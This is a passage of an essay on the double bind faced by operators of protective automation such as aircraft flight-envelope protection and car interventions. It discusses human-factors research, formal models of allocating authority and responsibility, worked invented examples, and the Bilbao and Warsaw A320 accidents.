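# The authority-responsibility double bind for operators of protective automation

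## What the double bind is and where the idea comes from

In a responsibility-authority double bind, a person is responsible for an outcome but lacks the authority to take the actions they think necessary, and others can fault them in hindsight whatever they choose. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and procedures, have used the term since the 1980s. Much of their early discussion was about people who worked with computer advisers, but the term also fits people who operate machines that can refuse a command.

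On 7 February 2001, an Iberia Airbus A320 was descending through gusts towards the runway at Bilbao when both pilots pulled back on their sidesticks to raise the nose for landing. The nose stayed down because the flight computers had activated a protection against stalling (the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle), which limited how far the pilots could raise it. The jet hit the runway hard enough to collapse its nose gear. *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), by Spain's accident investigation body, CIAIAC, attributed the crash to the protection, which had reacted to a mix of gusts and simultaneous pilot inputs that its designers had not considered. The wing's angle to the air never went above 10 degrees, short of the 12-degree threshold.

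### The terms

Protective automation keeps a machine or process within bounds that its designers consider safe by limiting, cancelling or replacing an operator's commands. The protection at Bilbao limited a command. An interlock cancels one when it keeps a press from starting while the guard is open, and a car replaces one when it brakes by itself while the driver is still pressing the accelerator.

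Such systems can make a wrong block, stopping a command that should have gone through, as happened at Bilbao, or a missed block, letting through a command they should have stopped. Designers can rarely reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. Billings (1991), in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a NASA memorandum for cockpit designers, airlines and pilots, described the same trade-off in warning systems, where a more sensitive alarm misses fewer real dangers but sounds falsely more often.

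Hard protection sets a limit the operator cannot exceed, while soft protection resists or warns but lets the operator push through. Billings found both kinds in the aircraft of the time. The American F-16 fighter had hard limits. In normal flight, pilots of the A320 airliner could not exceed set limits on pitch or bank unless they switched off parts of the flight-control computers. The Soviet MiG-29 and Su-27 fighters let the pilot go further, but the handling grew steadily worse. Pilots of the MD-11 airliner could override its protections by applying more force to the controls.

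Switching off those computers is a crude form of override, an operator's action that sets aside the machine's limit. It shows why authority and ability need to be distinguished. Authority is the power, by rule or by design, to decide what the system does, while ability is having the information, time, skill and working controls to act well. A crew a few seconds from the runway may have the authority to switch off a computer but no realistic chance of doing it in time.

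An operator's authority under the rules can also differ from the authority the system's design allows. Billings noted that US aviation regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority, so that he or she can carry ultimate responsibility for the flight. He also warned designers that hard limits put them, rather than the pilots, in ultimate command. A captain can therefore have legal command of an aircraft whose software enforces limits that its designers set years earlier and that the captain cannot override.

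Responsibility has two senses here. One is a duty to bring about an outcome, which a person carries beforehand. The other is being held to account for the outcome afterwards, by a court, an employer or colleagues. They usually go together, but a person can have to account for something that was never really in his or her charge. (Formal models add causal responsibility, the share of an outcome that depended on the human's own contribution rather than the machine's.)

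### From computer advisers to a general account

In *Cognitive Technologies*, a 1985 *AI Magazine* article that later works cite as 1986, David Woods analyzed a hypothetical "computer consultant" of a kind that engineers were then building for tasks such as medical diagnosis. The user starts a session and supplies the data that the machine prompts for. The machine returns a solution, perhaps with an explanation, and the user accepts or overrides it. The designers have focused on making the solutions usually correct, which leaves the user to gather data and filter out bad answers.

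The human also keeps responsibility for the outcome and, in principle, authority, since nothing forbids an override. Woods doubted that this authority was real in practice. A user who can only accept or reject a finished answer may start rejecting the machine's output every time, if necessary by finding or inventing grounds to call it unreliable. Or, if a mistaken override would have serious enough consequences, the user may stop deciding and go along with the machine whatever the circumstances. Woods pointed out that people who refer a problem to a human specialist generally pass on responsibility along with authority, whereas users who hand a problem to a computer consultant remain responsible for it.

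Woods borrowed an example from chip design. A program lays out an integrated circuit but leaves five wires unconnected, and an engineer has to connect them. The engineer does not know why the program put the parts where it did or why it could not connect the last five wires, so they have to think through the whole layout from the beginning.

Woods also suggested modeling the user's filtering task with signal detection theory, which describes performance with two quantities. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell correct machine answers from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before accepting or rejecting an answer, given the costs and benefits of the possible results. Woods's two habits look like criteria pushed to opposite extremes, where sensitivity no longer makes any difference. A user who is good at spotting bad answers may still accept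 all of them because the penalty for a mistaken override has shifted the criterion. If this is right, better training in spotting faults will not solve the problem on its own.

Woods based this analysis on an imagined system. He cited earlier reports of the same bind among users of simpler decision aids and operators whose plants had become more automated, but he conceded that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions.

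Nine years later Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, extended the idea to anyone who answers for an outcome without authority over the means, whether or not a computer is involved. Managers can create the bind from a distance by insisting that staff follow written procedures to the letter, as Hirschhorn found at a nuclear power plant. Because procedures never cover everything, staff can err by following them rigidly when events call for adaptation, or by adapting and getting it wrong. If the organisation punishes both kinds of error, staff risk punishment whichever they choose. Woods and colleagues described the research as limited but consistent in finding that organisations that split authority from responsibility cope poorly with surprises beyond their planned routines.

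They listed three ways in which an operator who receives advice from a machine can turn out to have been wrong: rejecting a solution that proves correct, following one that proves inadequate, or rightly distrusting the machine's solution but then failing to solve the problem alone. In the third case, the operator has to find the right answer as well as recognize the machine's error, often late and with the work half done, like the engineer with the five loose wires.

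### Hindsight

Each of these charges depends on whether the machine was right, which the operator could not know at the time. People who review the case later do know, and psychologists have measured how that knowledge distorts judgement.

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to see it as more probable and more foreseeable than it was. Woods and colleagues described the standard experiment, which Baruch Fischhoff introduced in 1975. Participants read about an event, and some of them learn how it ended. Different groups learn different endings, in case one ending was more likely from the start. Everyone then estimates the probability of each possible ending, and those who know an ending are told to ignore it. They still rate that ending as more likely than people who heard none do. Other experiments found that people also overestimate what others knew in advance and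 misremember what they themselves had known.

Outcome bias, which is closely related to hindsight bias, leads people to judge the same decision more harshly if it ended badly. In one study that Woods and colleagues cited, anaesthesiologists rated identical care as substandard when the patient came to harm and as up to standard when the outcome was neutral. Military officers showed the same bias when they assessed a hypothetical officer's decisions. Warning people about hindsight does not seem to help, but asking them to explain how each of the other possible outcomes could have happened has worked better.

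A hypothetical case shows how this affects an operator. Suppose that 95 of every 100 blocks are correct, the operator cannot tell which five are wrong, and a wrong block does as much harm as a wrong override. The best policy is never to override, but it still produces five bad outcomes, and after each one a reviewer can ask why the operator did not intervene. An operator who overrode every block would cause 95 bad outcomes, but would seem to have shown good judgment in the other five cases.

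The double bind is the claim that operators are exposed to blame from every side, but they may still deserve blame in some cases. Woods and colleagues accepted that some actions are clearly erroneous. They asked anyone who calls an action an error to state the standard they are using, and to apply it to how the person handled the problem rather than to how things turned out.

### When the machine blocks instead of advising

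Advice from a computer consultant has no effect until somebody acts on it, so an operator who does nothing at least delays it. With a block, doing nothing lets the machine's limit take effect, and the operator usually has less time to intervene. The three ways of being wrong still apply, but they take different forms, which change again when the operator has no override.

| Situation | Machine that advises | Machine that blocks, with an override | Machine that blocks, with no override |
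|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is right and the operator goes against it | Rejects good advice | Overrides a correct block | Cannot happen |
| The machine is wrong and the operator goes along | Follows bad advice | Leaves a wrong block in place | Has no choice at that moment |
| The machine is wrong, the operator sees it, and the attempt to put things right fails | Diagnoses or plans badly alone | Overrides too late, or handles the machine badly afterwards | Tries the remaining controls without success |

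An override therefore does not remove the double bind. It gives the operator authority, but also makes them answerable both for using it and for not using it. Whether the operator is better off depends on ability. An override gives real control to an operator who has time to think, can see why the machine has intervened and has practised flying or driving without the protection. For an operator with none of these, it mainly adds a new way to be at fault. Woods's old question about the computer consultant, whether the user truly has the authority to override it in practice, also applies to a guarded switch in a cockpit.

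Removing the override means nobody can blame an operator for defeating a correct block, which protects both the operator and everyone nearby. But an operator who meets a wrong block can then do nothing about it. The operator no longer faces a dilemma, because there is no choice to make, but still has responsibility without authority, the other half of the double bind.

Operators can still be blamed for what they did earlier, when they had options. People may ask why the crew let the aircraft get so close to the limit, or why they did not break off the approach sooner. At Bilbao, CIAIAC named the protection's activation as the cause, but also observed that an earlier go-around might have let the aircraft recover level flight before the impact. That is a sensible observation for safety investigators to record, but someone looking for a culprit would read it as an accusation.

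Missed blocks, in which the operator gives a harmful command and the machine lets it through, fit the table less well. The fault seems to be the operator's alone, but a person who has worked for years with a reliable limit may come to treat the absence of a block as approval. Billings raised this worry about pilots, asking if those who believe the system protects them from control errors will be less mindful of safe limits. He added that pilots keep their responsibilities whatever protections the aircraft has, and that the protections can fail.

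### Billings's premise

Charles Billings proposed a principle that would rule out the double bind. Woods and colleagues quoted it as the basis of his approach: if people are to remain responsible for safe operation, they "must retain effective authority". Billings called the pilot's ultimate responsibility for safety axiomatic in civil aviation and drew a chain of requirements from it. To command, the pilot must have an active role in the flight, which requires information about it. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, which must therefore behave predictably. The automation should also monitor the pilot, and each must know what the other intends to do.

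These requirements explain the word "effective", because they concern ability more than authority. A captain who has the legal right to overrule the computer but doesn't know what it is doing meets almost none of them.

The premise is a conditional that can be satisfied in two ways. Designers can give the operator final authority, or institutions can stop holding the operator responsible for what the machine did. Billings argued for the operator's authority. His warning that hard limits put designers in ultimate command suggests the second solution, though he did not ask whether designers should then be held responsible for the result.

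Protective automation exists because operators make mistakes. Billings considered human error a contributing factor in roughly two-thirds of airline accidents, and he counted limits like the A320's among the ways of making an aircraft tolerant of error, so he did not condemn hard protection outright. He thought that whether a pilot in a dire emergency should be able to go up to or beyond the aircraft's limits was a fundamental question, but that such emergencies were too rare to supply much evidence either way.

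Woods and colleagues would treat the accident figures with some suspicion. Investigators typically attribute about three-quarters of critical incidents in large systems to human error, but they do so knowing the outcome. Belief in that figure has led designers to limit what operators can do. If this account is right, the double bind partly sustains itself, because investigators blame operators in hindsight, designers then reduce the operators' authority, and operators are still held responsible for the next accident. The protections are not necessarily a mistake, since a limit can save many lives and still put the operator in an unfair position.

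### Neighbouring ideas

The double bind differs from a problem it is easily confused with, which Bainbridge (1983) described in *Ironies of Automation* two years before Woods's article. Designers who distrust the operator automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But manual skill fades without use, and even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. An operator who takes over therefore needs more skill than usual but is likely to have less. This is a problem of ability, and an operator may have it despite complete authority over the plant. A double bind can arise without any loss of ability, as when an alert and well-practised pilot runs into a hard limit.

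Two other terms concern blame. The moral crumple zone is Madeleine Elish's name for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure of a wider system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The term describes misplaced blame after a failure, whereas the double bind exists beforehand, in the way a job divides authority from responsibility, and can affect what an operator does even when nothing goes wrong. A double bind often produces a moral crumple zone, but an operator can also be wrongly blamed for a failure without ever having wanted to do something the machine forbade. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed, because the operator could not control what it did and its makers could not foresee it. A double bind presents the opposite problem, because everyone knows to blame the operator on duty.

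## When a machine should have the last word: the formal arguments

Engineers who design highly automated cars have extended the double bind into a rule for dividing work between people and machines. It puts three things in order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Each term refers to a share of the control task. People should not have to answer for more of the task than they have authority over, because that would be unfair. They also should not have authority over more of it than they can handle with the skill, time and tools available, because they would probably do it badly.

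If the automation wrongly blocks an operator who has no override, the first limit is violated. Adding an override that the operator has no time to use satisfies the first limit but violates the second. The designers of one European prototype car knowingly included such an override because liability law and vehicle regulations required it. The car could brake by itself in emergencies too sudden for human reactions, but the driver could still take back control. If a court later treats that override as proof that the driver was in charge, the law will have caused the mismatch.

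Like Billings's premise, the rule can be met either by giving operators more authority, along with the means to use it, or by holding them responsible for less. But the shares are hard to measure. A court may split liability 20 to 80 after an accident, though beforehand there is usually only a loose understanding that developers are responsible for making a machine that meets current standards, and operators for using it as the manual describes. A system can also satisfy the rule while hurting more people than one that breaks it, and comparing the harm requires estimating how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

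### Comparing the errors of people and machines

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should have the job of detecting failures. It rests on expected value: multiply the cost or benefit of each possible result by its probability, add these up, and choose whichever candidate has the better total. The inputs are each candidate's probability of missing a failure and of raising a false alarm, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often failures occur in the first place. If costs are measured against a correct decision, those inputs combine like this:

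expected loss = (p × m × M) + ((1 − p) × f × F)

Here p is the probability of a failure, m the probability of missing one and M the cost of a miss, while f is the probability of a false alarm when nothing is wrong and F is its cost. The calculation is done once with the person's m and f and once with the machine's. In the usual case, where the machine misses less but raises more false alarms, it should have the job if

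(reduction in m) ÷ (increase in f) > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (F ÷ M)

The right-hand side grows quickly as dangerous cases become rarer. If 2 cases in 100 are dangerous and a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, it equals 49 × 0.5, or 24.5. The machine then has to cut the miss rate by more than 24.5 percentage points for every point it adds to the false-alarm rate. A protection that looks very accurate can fail this test because dangerous cases are so rare.

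In protective automation, a miss is a failure to block when the system should have, and a false alarm is a block when it shouldn't have. The criterion assigns a single weight to each kind of error, regardless of who suffers it. Blame that falls on the operator has no effect unless someone includes it in those weights.

Expected value is also only one possible standard, as Sheridan and Parasuraman recognized, and a different standard can change which option is best. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on systems that shift tasks between people and computers, describes a simulation of the emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. The procedure finished soonest, on average, when the automation gave the operator a limited time to veto each action before carrying it out. But the operator's mental workload was lowest when the automation acted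 at once and told the operator afterwards.

### Rejecting a take-off

Inagaki's own analysis concerns an engine failure while an airliner is accelerating down the runway. The standard rule depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The pilot should abandon the take-off if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise continue, climb out and make an emergency landing. The rule is simple, but the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop, and pull back the throttles.

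Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model, the sensor can give a false alert. The pilot can also misread the situation, since a burst tyre or a bird strike may produce symptoms like those of a failed engine, and may hesitate if unsure whether the alert is right. Wrong and late decisions both lead to losses that depend on the circumstances. Inagaki then calculated the expected loss, given an alert, with the pilot in charge and with the computer in charge.

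The pilot should decide whether to abort the takeoff when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the better choice depends on the situation. Speed matters because a second spent checking a doubtful alert does little harm early in the run, but close to V1 it can use up the remaining runway.

Inagaki also looked for a way to leave the pilot in charge throughout. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure, and some pilots get it wrong. A display that showed "Go" or "Abort" would remove that step, improving the pilot's ability without changing his or her authority. But when Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested better displays, people still decided less accurately than when authority shifted between human and computer.

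The result depends on the assumptions about hesitation and error, and the case for letting the crew decide would be stronger if they never hesitated. It also covers only who should decide, not who should be held responsible for the decision. In a 2000 paper on the same analysis, Inagaki noted that the pilot usually bears full responsibility for continuing or aborting the takeoff. If the computer takes over near V1 and aborts because of a false alert, a pilot who still bears full responsibility is in a double bind.

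### Blocking a lane change

The take-off computer decides in the pilot's place. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) considers a case closer to a blocked command, in which a driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The car's computer can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that it takes more force to turn (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering for a while (hard protection).

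To prevent the collision, the computer must detect that the driver is about to change lanes and recognize that it is unsafe. Inagaki and Sheridan assumed that these two judgements fail independently, so that their probabilities can be multiplied:

- Hard protection: P(detects the lane change) × P(recognizes the danger)
- Soft protection: the same product × P(driver gives way to the stiffer wheel)
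- Warning: the same product × P(driver heeds the warning)

The additional factor is a probability, so it cannot raise the result. Hard protection therefore prevents at least as many of these collisions as the alternatives, however poor the sensors are. This result is only weak support for hard protection, because it would also hold for a car that blocked nearly every lane change.

When the lane change is safe, all three designs have the same probability of intervening wrongly, which is P(detects the lane change) × P(mistakes safe for unsafe). But a warning only annoys the driver and a stiff wheel takes some extra force, while a hard block prevents a proper manoeuvre. Inagaki and Sheridan described these drawbacks without quantifying them, and they did not say how often lane changes are unsafe. Their formulas therefore show that hard protection is best at stopping accidents, but not that it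 is best overall.

They expected wrong blocks to continue even as sensors improve, because engineers prefer false alarms to misses and no single threshold will suit drivers who differ in skill and in how they judge risk. The computer could make fewer mistakes by waiting until the last moment to judge, but a driver would then have less time to react to a warning, which strengthens the case for a machine that acts by itself.

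### An invented veto

This example uses made-up figures for the missing harms and frequencies. Suppose an operator gives 1,000 commands, of which 20 are unsafe. A machine stops 95% of the unsafe commands and wrongly blocks 1% of the 980 safe ones, and the operator cannot override it. A bad outcome is either an unsafe command that takes effect or a safe one that does not.

Per 1,000 commands, there are 20 bad outcomes without the machine and 10.8 with it: one missed block and 9.8 wrong blocks. If a missed block counts as a loss of 100 and a wrong block as a loss of 50, the machine reduces the mean loss per command from 2.0 to 0.59. It cuts the miss rate by 95 percentage points while adding one point of false alarms, and a cut of 24.5 points would have been enough to break even. The machine would remain worthwhile until it wrongly blocked almost 3.9% of safe commands. Even if operators grew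 careless and gave twice as many unsafe commands, the mean loss with the machine would be only 0.68.

The same figures look much worse from the operator's position. About nine in ten of the remaining bad outcomes are wrong blocks, in which the machine stopped a correct command. None of these would have happened without the machine. Better commands from the operator could in principle have prevented all 20 of the earlier bad outcomes, but would now prevent only one of the 10.8. Even though the veto is a good idea, an employer who still holds the operator responsible for every bad outcome is asking for something impossible.

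The veto also helps some operators more than others. Someone who gives fewer than about five unsafe commands per 1,000 would have a lower expected loss without it, because it would catch too few mistakes to make up for the good commands it blocks, which are just as numerous as for other operators. The best operators therefore have the most reason to resent the veto, even though it is right for the group.

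An operator override is the obvious remedy, but it can increase the mean loss. Suppose operators override 60% of the wrong blocks and 20% of the right ones. They rescue 5.88 safe commands and let through another 3.8 unsafe ones. Bad outcomes fall to 8.72, which looks like an improvement if only incidents are counted, but the mean loss rises to 0.676 because letting through an unsafe command causes a greater loss than blocking a safe one.

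Part of the trouble is that these operators override too readily. A right block prevents a loss of 100 and a wrong one causes a loss of 50, so overriding is worthwhile only if the operator is more than two-thirds sure that the block is wrong. About 34% of blocks are wrong, so the operator needs fairly strong additional evidence. The standard version of the signal-detection model that Woods suggested uses two overlapping bell curves of equal width. In that model, operators with the same sensitivity as these would do best to override about a quarter of the wrong blocks and 4% of the right ones. Their mean loss would then be 0.54, slightly lower than under the hard veto.

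| Arrangement (invented figures, per 1,000 commands) | Unsafe commands that take effect | Safe commands that stay blocked | All bad outcomes | Mean loss per command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Veto, no override | 1 | 9.8 | 10.8 | 0.59 |
| Veto, override used too readily | 4.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 0.676 |
| Veto, override used at the best threshold | 1.7 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 0.54 |

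Even the best policy leaves 7.4 wrong blocks in place, and each can be criticized in hindsight. If this criticism makes operators quicker to override, their policy moves towards the one in the row above, which has higher losses.

### How much of the outcome was the operator's

Expected losses do not show how far the operator influenced what happened. For that, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, devised a measure of causal responsibility:

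Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action the whole system takes, and Y is everything the automation contributes, from its sensor readings to the action it selects. H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, for a set of possible actions with probabilities p. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows Y. Douer and Meyer attributed this remaining uncertainty to the human, so the ratio runs from 0, where the automation fully determines the action, to 1, where the action is independent of the automation.

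Suppose a machine recommends "act" in half of all cases and "wait" in the other half, and an operator follows the recommendation 90% of the time, whichever it is. The final action is also split evenly, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the action, so the operator's causal responsibility is 0.47. If the operator always follows the recommendation, no uncertainty remains and the responsibility is zero. It is also zero if the machine carries out its choice and the operator cannot intervene.

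An operator can have full authority and no causal responsibility. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) calculates this for a dairy, where a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty and a worker then starts the cleaning cycle. The alerts are right 99.975% of the time, and the workers estimated that their own guesses are right 90% of the time. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels, and checking an empty one costs 750. Even when the worker suspects a false alert, obeying it costs about 11 shekels on average, compared with about 748 for checking. A rational worker therefore always obeys, and has no causal responsibility when a false alert eventually leads them to flush a full tank.

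Douer and Meyer's main example was a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or harmless and leaves the final decision to a human. The human's causal responsibility depends mostly on how well the machine tells the two apart compared with the human. It is about half when both have equally high sensitivity, below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, and close to zero when it is more than triple. Responsibility can rise if human and machine weigh the two kinds of error very differently, because the human then has a reason to depart from the machine's advice. With a threefold difference in sensitivity and response criteria more than ten times apart, responsibility reached 40 to 50%.

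These figures assume a perfectly rational human who knows all the probabilities. Douer and Meyer presented the model as a standard to test against real behaviour. They warned that wrongly calling a human responsible for what the automation did could expose that person to unjustified legal liability.

The measure has two oddities that matter for anyone using it to assign blame. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1, because the measure reflects only how independent the choice is of the machine, not how good it is. A score of 0 describes the operator's policy, and an operator who scores 0 may still have been able to act differently. The dairy worker, for example, could have climbed the ladder and looked into the tank. A court may give that more weight than the fact that a sensible worker would never have done so.

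The measure can show how much an override changes the operator's causal responsibility in the invented veto example. The calculation takes the operator's command as given and defines Z as whether the command takes effect. Under the hard veto, the machine completely determines Z, so the operator's causal responsibility is zero. It is about 0.19 with the override that operators use too readily, and about 0.08 with the override at the best threshold. The operator scores lower when performing better, which is a good reason for designers not to treat a high score as a goal. Because the score is an average over all cases, it cannot establish who was responsible for a particular one.

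### Billings's premise against the numbers

Billings held that people who are to remain responsible for safety must keep effective authority. If that means the operator must always have the last word, the invented example counts against it, because the hard veto does less harm than an override used the way most of those operators use it. Some laws come close to requiring that the operator always have the last word. Inagaki and Sheridan cited the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. They pointed out that if the human must always be in control, a car may not brake or block a lane change on its own.

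They reply, as Inagaki did before them, that some decisions come too fast for people. Inagaki called Billings's principle reasonable but doubted that it always holds. He quoted the engineer William Rouse, who had argued in 1988 that people need an aid most when they have the least attention to spare for it. Someone with enough capacity to instruct and monitor the aid could probably do the task without it. Inagaki's example was a system that keeps combat aircraft from hitting the ground. It first warns the pilot to pull up and does nothing more if the pilot responds aggressively enough. If the pilot does not respond, it takes control. Inagaki considered this a violation of the principle, although the pilot gets the first chance to act. A pilot who has not reacted would seem to gain little from also having final authority.

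This reply is convincing when a collision is a second or two away, but it does not justify every hard limit. When an interlock keeps a factory press from starting, there is time to telephone a supervisor, so a veto can be justified only by the error rates.

Inagaki and Sheridan also wrote that when an operator had extremely little time, "it may not be wise" to assume that the operator was responsible just because he or she had every authority. Drivers in simulators liked having their actions blocked less than they liked automatic braking, and the remedy Inagaki and Sheridan proposed for unwelcome blocks was to let the human override the machine. But using an override takes time, so it may not help when the machine has a veto because events move so fast.

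A better defense of Billings is that responsibility should move with authority. A hard veto refutes his premise only if the operator stays responsible for what the veto does. If designers take a decision away from operators because nobody could make it in time, the operators are excused for the same reason when the decision turns out badly. The people who chose the machine's threshold had months to think about it, and they knew, or could have estimated, that it would block some safe commands.

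Moving responsibility to manufacturers can give them a reason to weaken the protection. In the invented example, the veto prevents losses of 1,900 per 1,000 commands and causes losses of 490 through wrong blocks. A manufacturer who had to pay the 490 and gained nothing from the 1,900 would do best to loosen the limit or leave it out. The people who benefit from the veto could pay for the wrong blocks and still be much better off. A criminal record or a lost licence is harder to compensate, so operators need direct protection from those.

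Operators would still answer for what they control. That includes all 20 unsafe commands, even the 19 that the machine catches, and the use of any override that leaves enough time for judgement. Woods and colleagues wanted anyone who calls an action an error to have a standard for judging it, and the example supplies one for the override. The reviewer should ask whether the evidence available at the time could have made the operator more than two-thirds sure that the block was wrong.

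## How accident investigators have explained failures of protective systems

International rules bar air accident investigators from assigning blame. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, first adopted these rules in 1951. The current edition, *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024), makes preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) explains that any proceedings to apportion blame must be separate from the investigation.

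Investigators still have to name causes, which the annex defines as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to the accident. They may also name contributing factors, whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. Under both definitions, naming a cause or contributing factor does not imply fault or liability.

These definitions leave much to investigators' judgment. Most crashes involve dozens of conditions whose absence would have helped, and neither definition specifies which to put first, or whether to call a pilot's decision the cause and a design feature only a factor.

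The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) complained in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) that a paragraph headed "causes" is often the only part of a long report that journalists read, and that readers take it as a list of culprits. The federation wants investigators to write only of contributing factors, as those in Australia, Brazil and several other countries already do. It is probably right about the readers, although a pilots' body has an obvious interest in gentler wording. A new label would not settle which factors belong on the list, which is what investigators have disagreed about most.

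### Warsaw, 1993: a lock that worked as designed

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. The crash killed one of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers.

After touchdown an airliner slows with wheel brakes, engine reversers that redirect thrust forwards, and spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air. A reverser that opened during a climb had destroyed a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, killing all 223 people on board. The A320's computers therefore kept both locked until the aircraft met a test for being on the ground:

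- The spoilers opened if the shock absorbers of both main landing gear legs carried at least 6,300 kg each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers opened only if both shock absorbers were compressed.
- The wheel brakes had no such lock, but in their normal mode they needed the wheels on both sides to be spinning.

Other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. The crew added about 20 knots to their speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The tower told them to expect wind from ahead and to the right, so the pilot landed with the right wing low, the usual technique in a crosswind. But a weather front was crossing the airport and the tower's wind data were late. By touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10 knots.

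The right wheels touched down first. The extra speed gave the wings enough lift to keep the left leg from triggering its switch for another nine seconds. During that time, the aircraft failed every version of the test.

| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | Right wheels touch; the pilot then tries the brakes, without effect |
| 4 | 1,112 m | Crew select full reverse |
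| 9 | 1,525 m | Left wheels touch and the lock releases |
| 11 | 1,680 m | Spoilers fully open |
| 14 | 1,900 m | Reversers at full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

In its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), Poland's Main Commission for aircraft accident investigation attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions after they heard about the windshear. It added that design features had limited their use of the brakes and that the manual had not told them enough about landing distances at higher speeds. It also found that a crew could not override the lock even in an emergency, and it asked Airbus to study an emergency control that would work regardless of the computers' test.

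The commission had good reasons for criticizing the crew. The pilots' displays showed the tailwind, and they had talked about the change in the wind. They could have abandoned the landing, and the commission thought this was still feasible after the late touchdown. But the pilots wrongly believed that both sets of wheels were down.

The recorded speeds and distances allow a rough estimate of how much the lock mattered. The aircraft covered 413 m between the selection of reverse and the release of the lock. If the spoilers and reversers had started working as soon as the crew selected reverse, and had slowed the aircraft as well as they later did, it would have needed about 200 m less runway. The commission calculated that the aircraft needed at least 310 m more runway than it had, so it would still have run off the end, but at around 50 knots instead of 72. If everything had started when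 the right wheels touched down, the aircraft would have needed closer to 400 m less runway, and could perhaps have stopped in time. To make that much difference, the crew would have had to use an override within a few seconds, before they knew that anything was locked.

Both the crew's decisions and the lock thus meet ICAO's definition of a contributing factor. In its wording, the commission ranked them, treating the crew's decisions as the cause and the design as something that "also affected" their actions. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998), a NASA-funded review of how pilots and cockpit automation fail to coordinate, Woods and Sarter noted that "performed as designed" was a standard reply from designers after such events. They did not want investigators to blame designer error instead of pilot error, because each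 accident has several contributors, none sufficient alone.

### How flight envelope protection works

The Warsaw lock was a simple yes-or-no test. The protection that kept the nose down at Bilbao belongs to a more complex system, which was also involved in the next two cases. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. The A320 was the first airliner whose computers enforced the whole envelope.

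In an Airbus of this type, the sidestick sends signals to computers, which determine how to move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, called normal law, pulling the stick back commands a load factor (the force of the manoeuvre as a multiple of gravity), which the computers limit to 2.5 g. They also keep the nose between 30 degrees above the horizon and 15 degrees below it, and limit bank and speed.

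Stall protection depends on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Beyond a first threshold, the stick commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor, and holding it fully back commands the highest angle the computers allow, slightly below the stall angle. If the angle keeps rising, the automatic throttle can also apply full power, regardless of the thrust levers' position.

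The protections depend on accurate data. When enough sensors or computers fail, the system switches to alternate law, which lacks some of the protections, or to direct law, which has none and lets the stick move the control surfaces directly. Air France 447 had lost its stall protection in this way before it stalled over the Atlantic in 2009. Boeing chose soft protection for its 777, in which the control column gets heavier near a limit.

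Airbus argues that a hard limit gives pilots more freedom in an emergency. A pilot who has to avoid another aircraft can pull the stick all the way back at once. Without the protection, the pilot would have to approach the limit cautiously to keep from stalling or damaging the aircraft.

Critics cite China Airlines 006, a Boeing 747 that fell into a near-vertical dive off California in 1985. The crew saved everyone aboard by pulling out at an estimated 5.5 g, more than twice the design limit, though this damaged the tail. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have made that recovery much less likely. Airbus replied that its protections would have prevented the dive. That reply is fair if the protections are working when the trouble starts, but it does not address an aircraft that has already left the flight envelope for some other reason, or one whose computers wrongly indicate that it has.

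### Qantas 72: a dive in clear air

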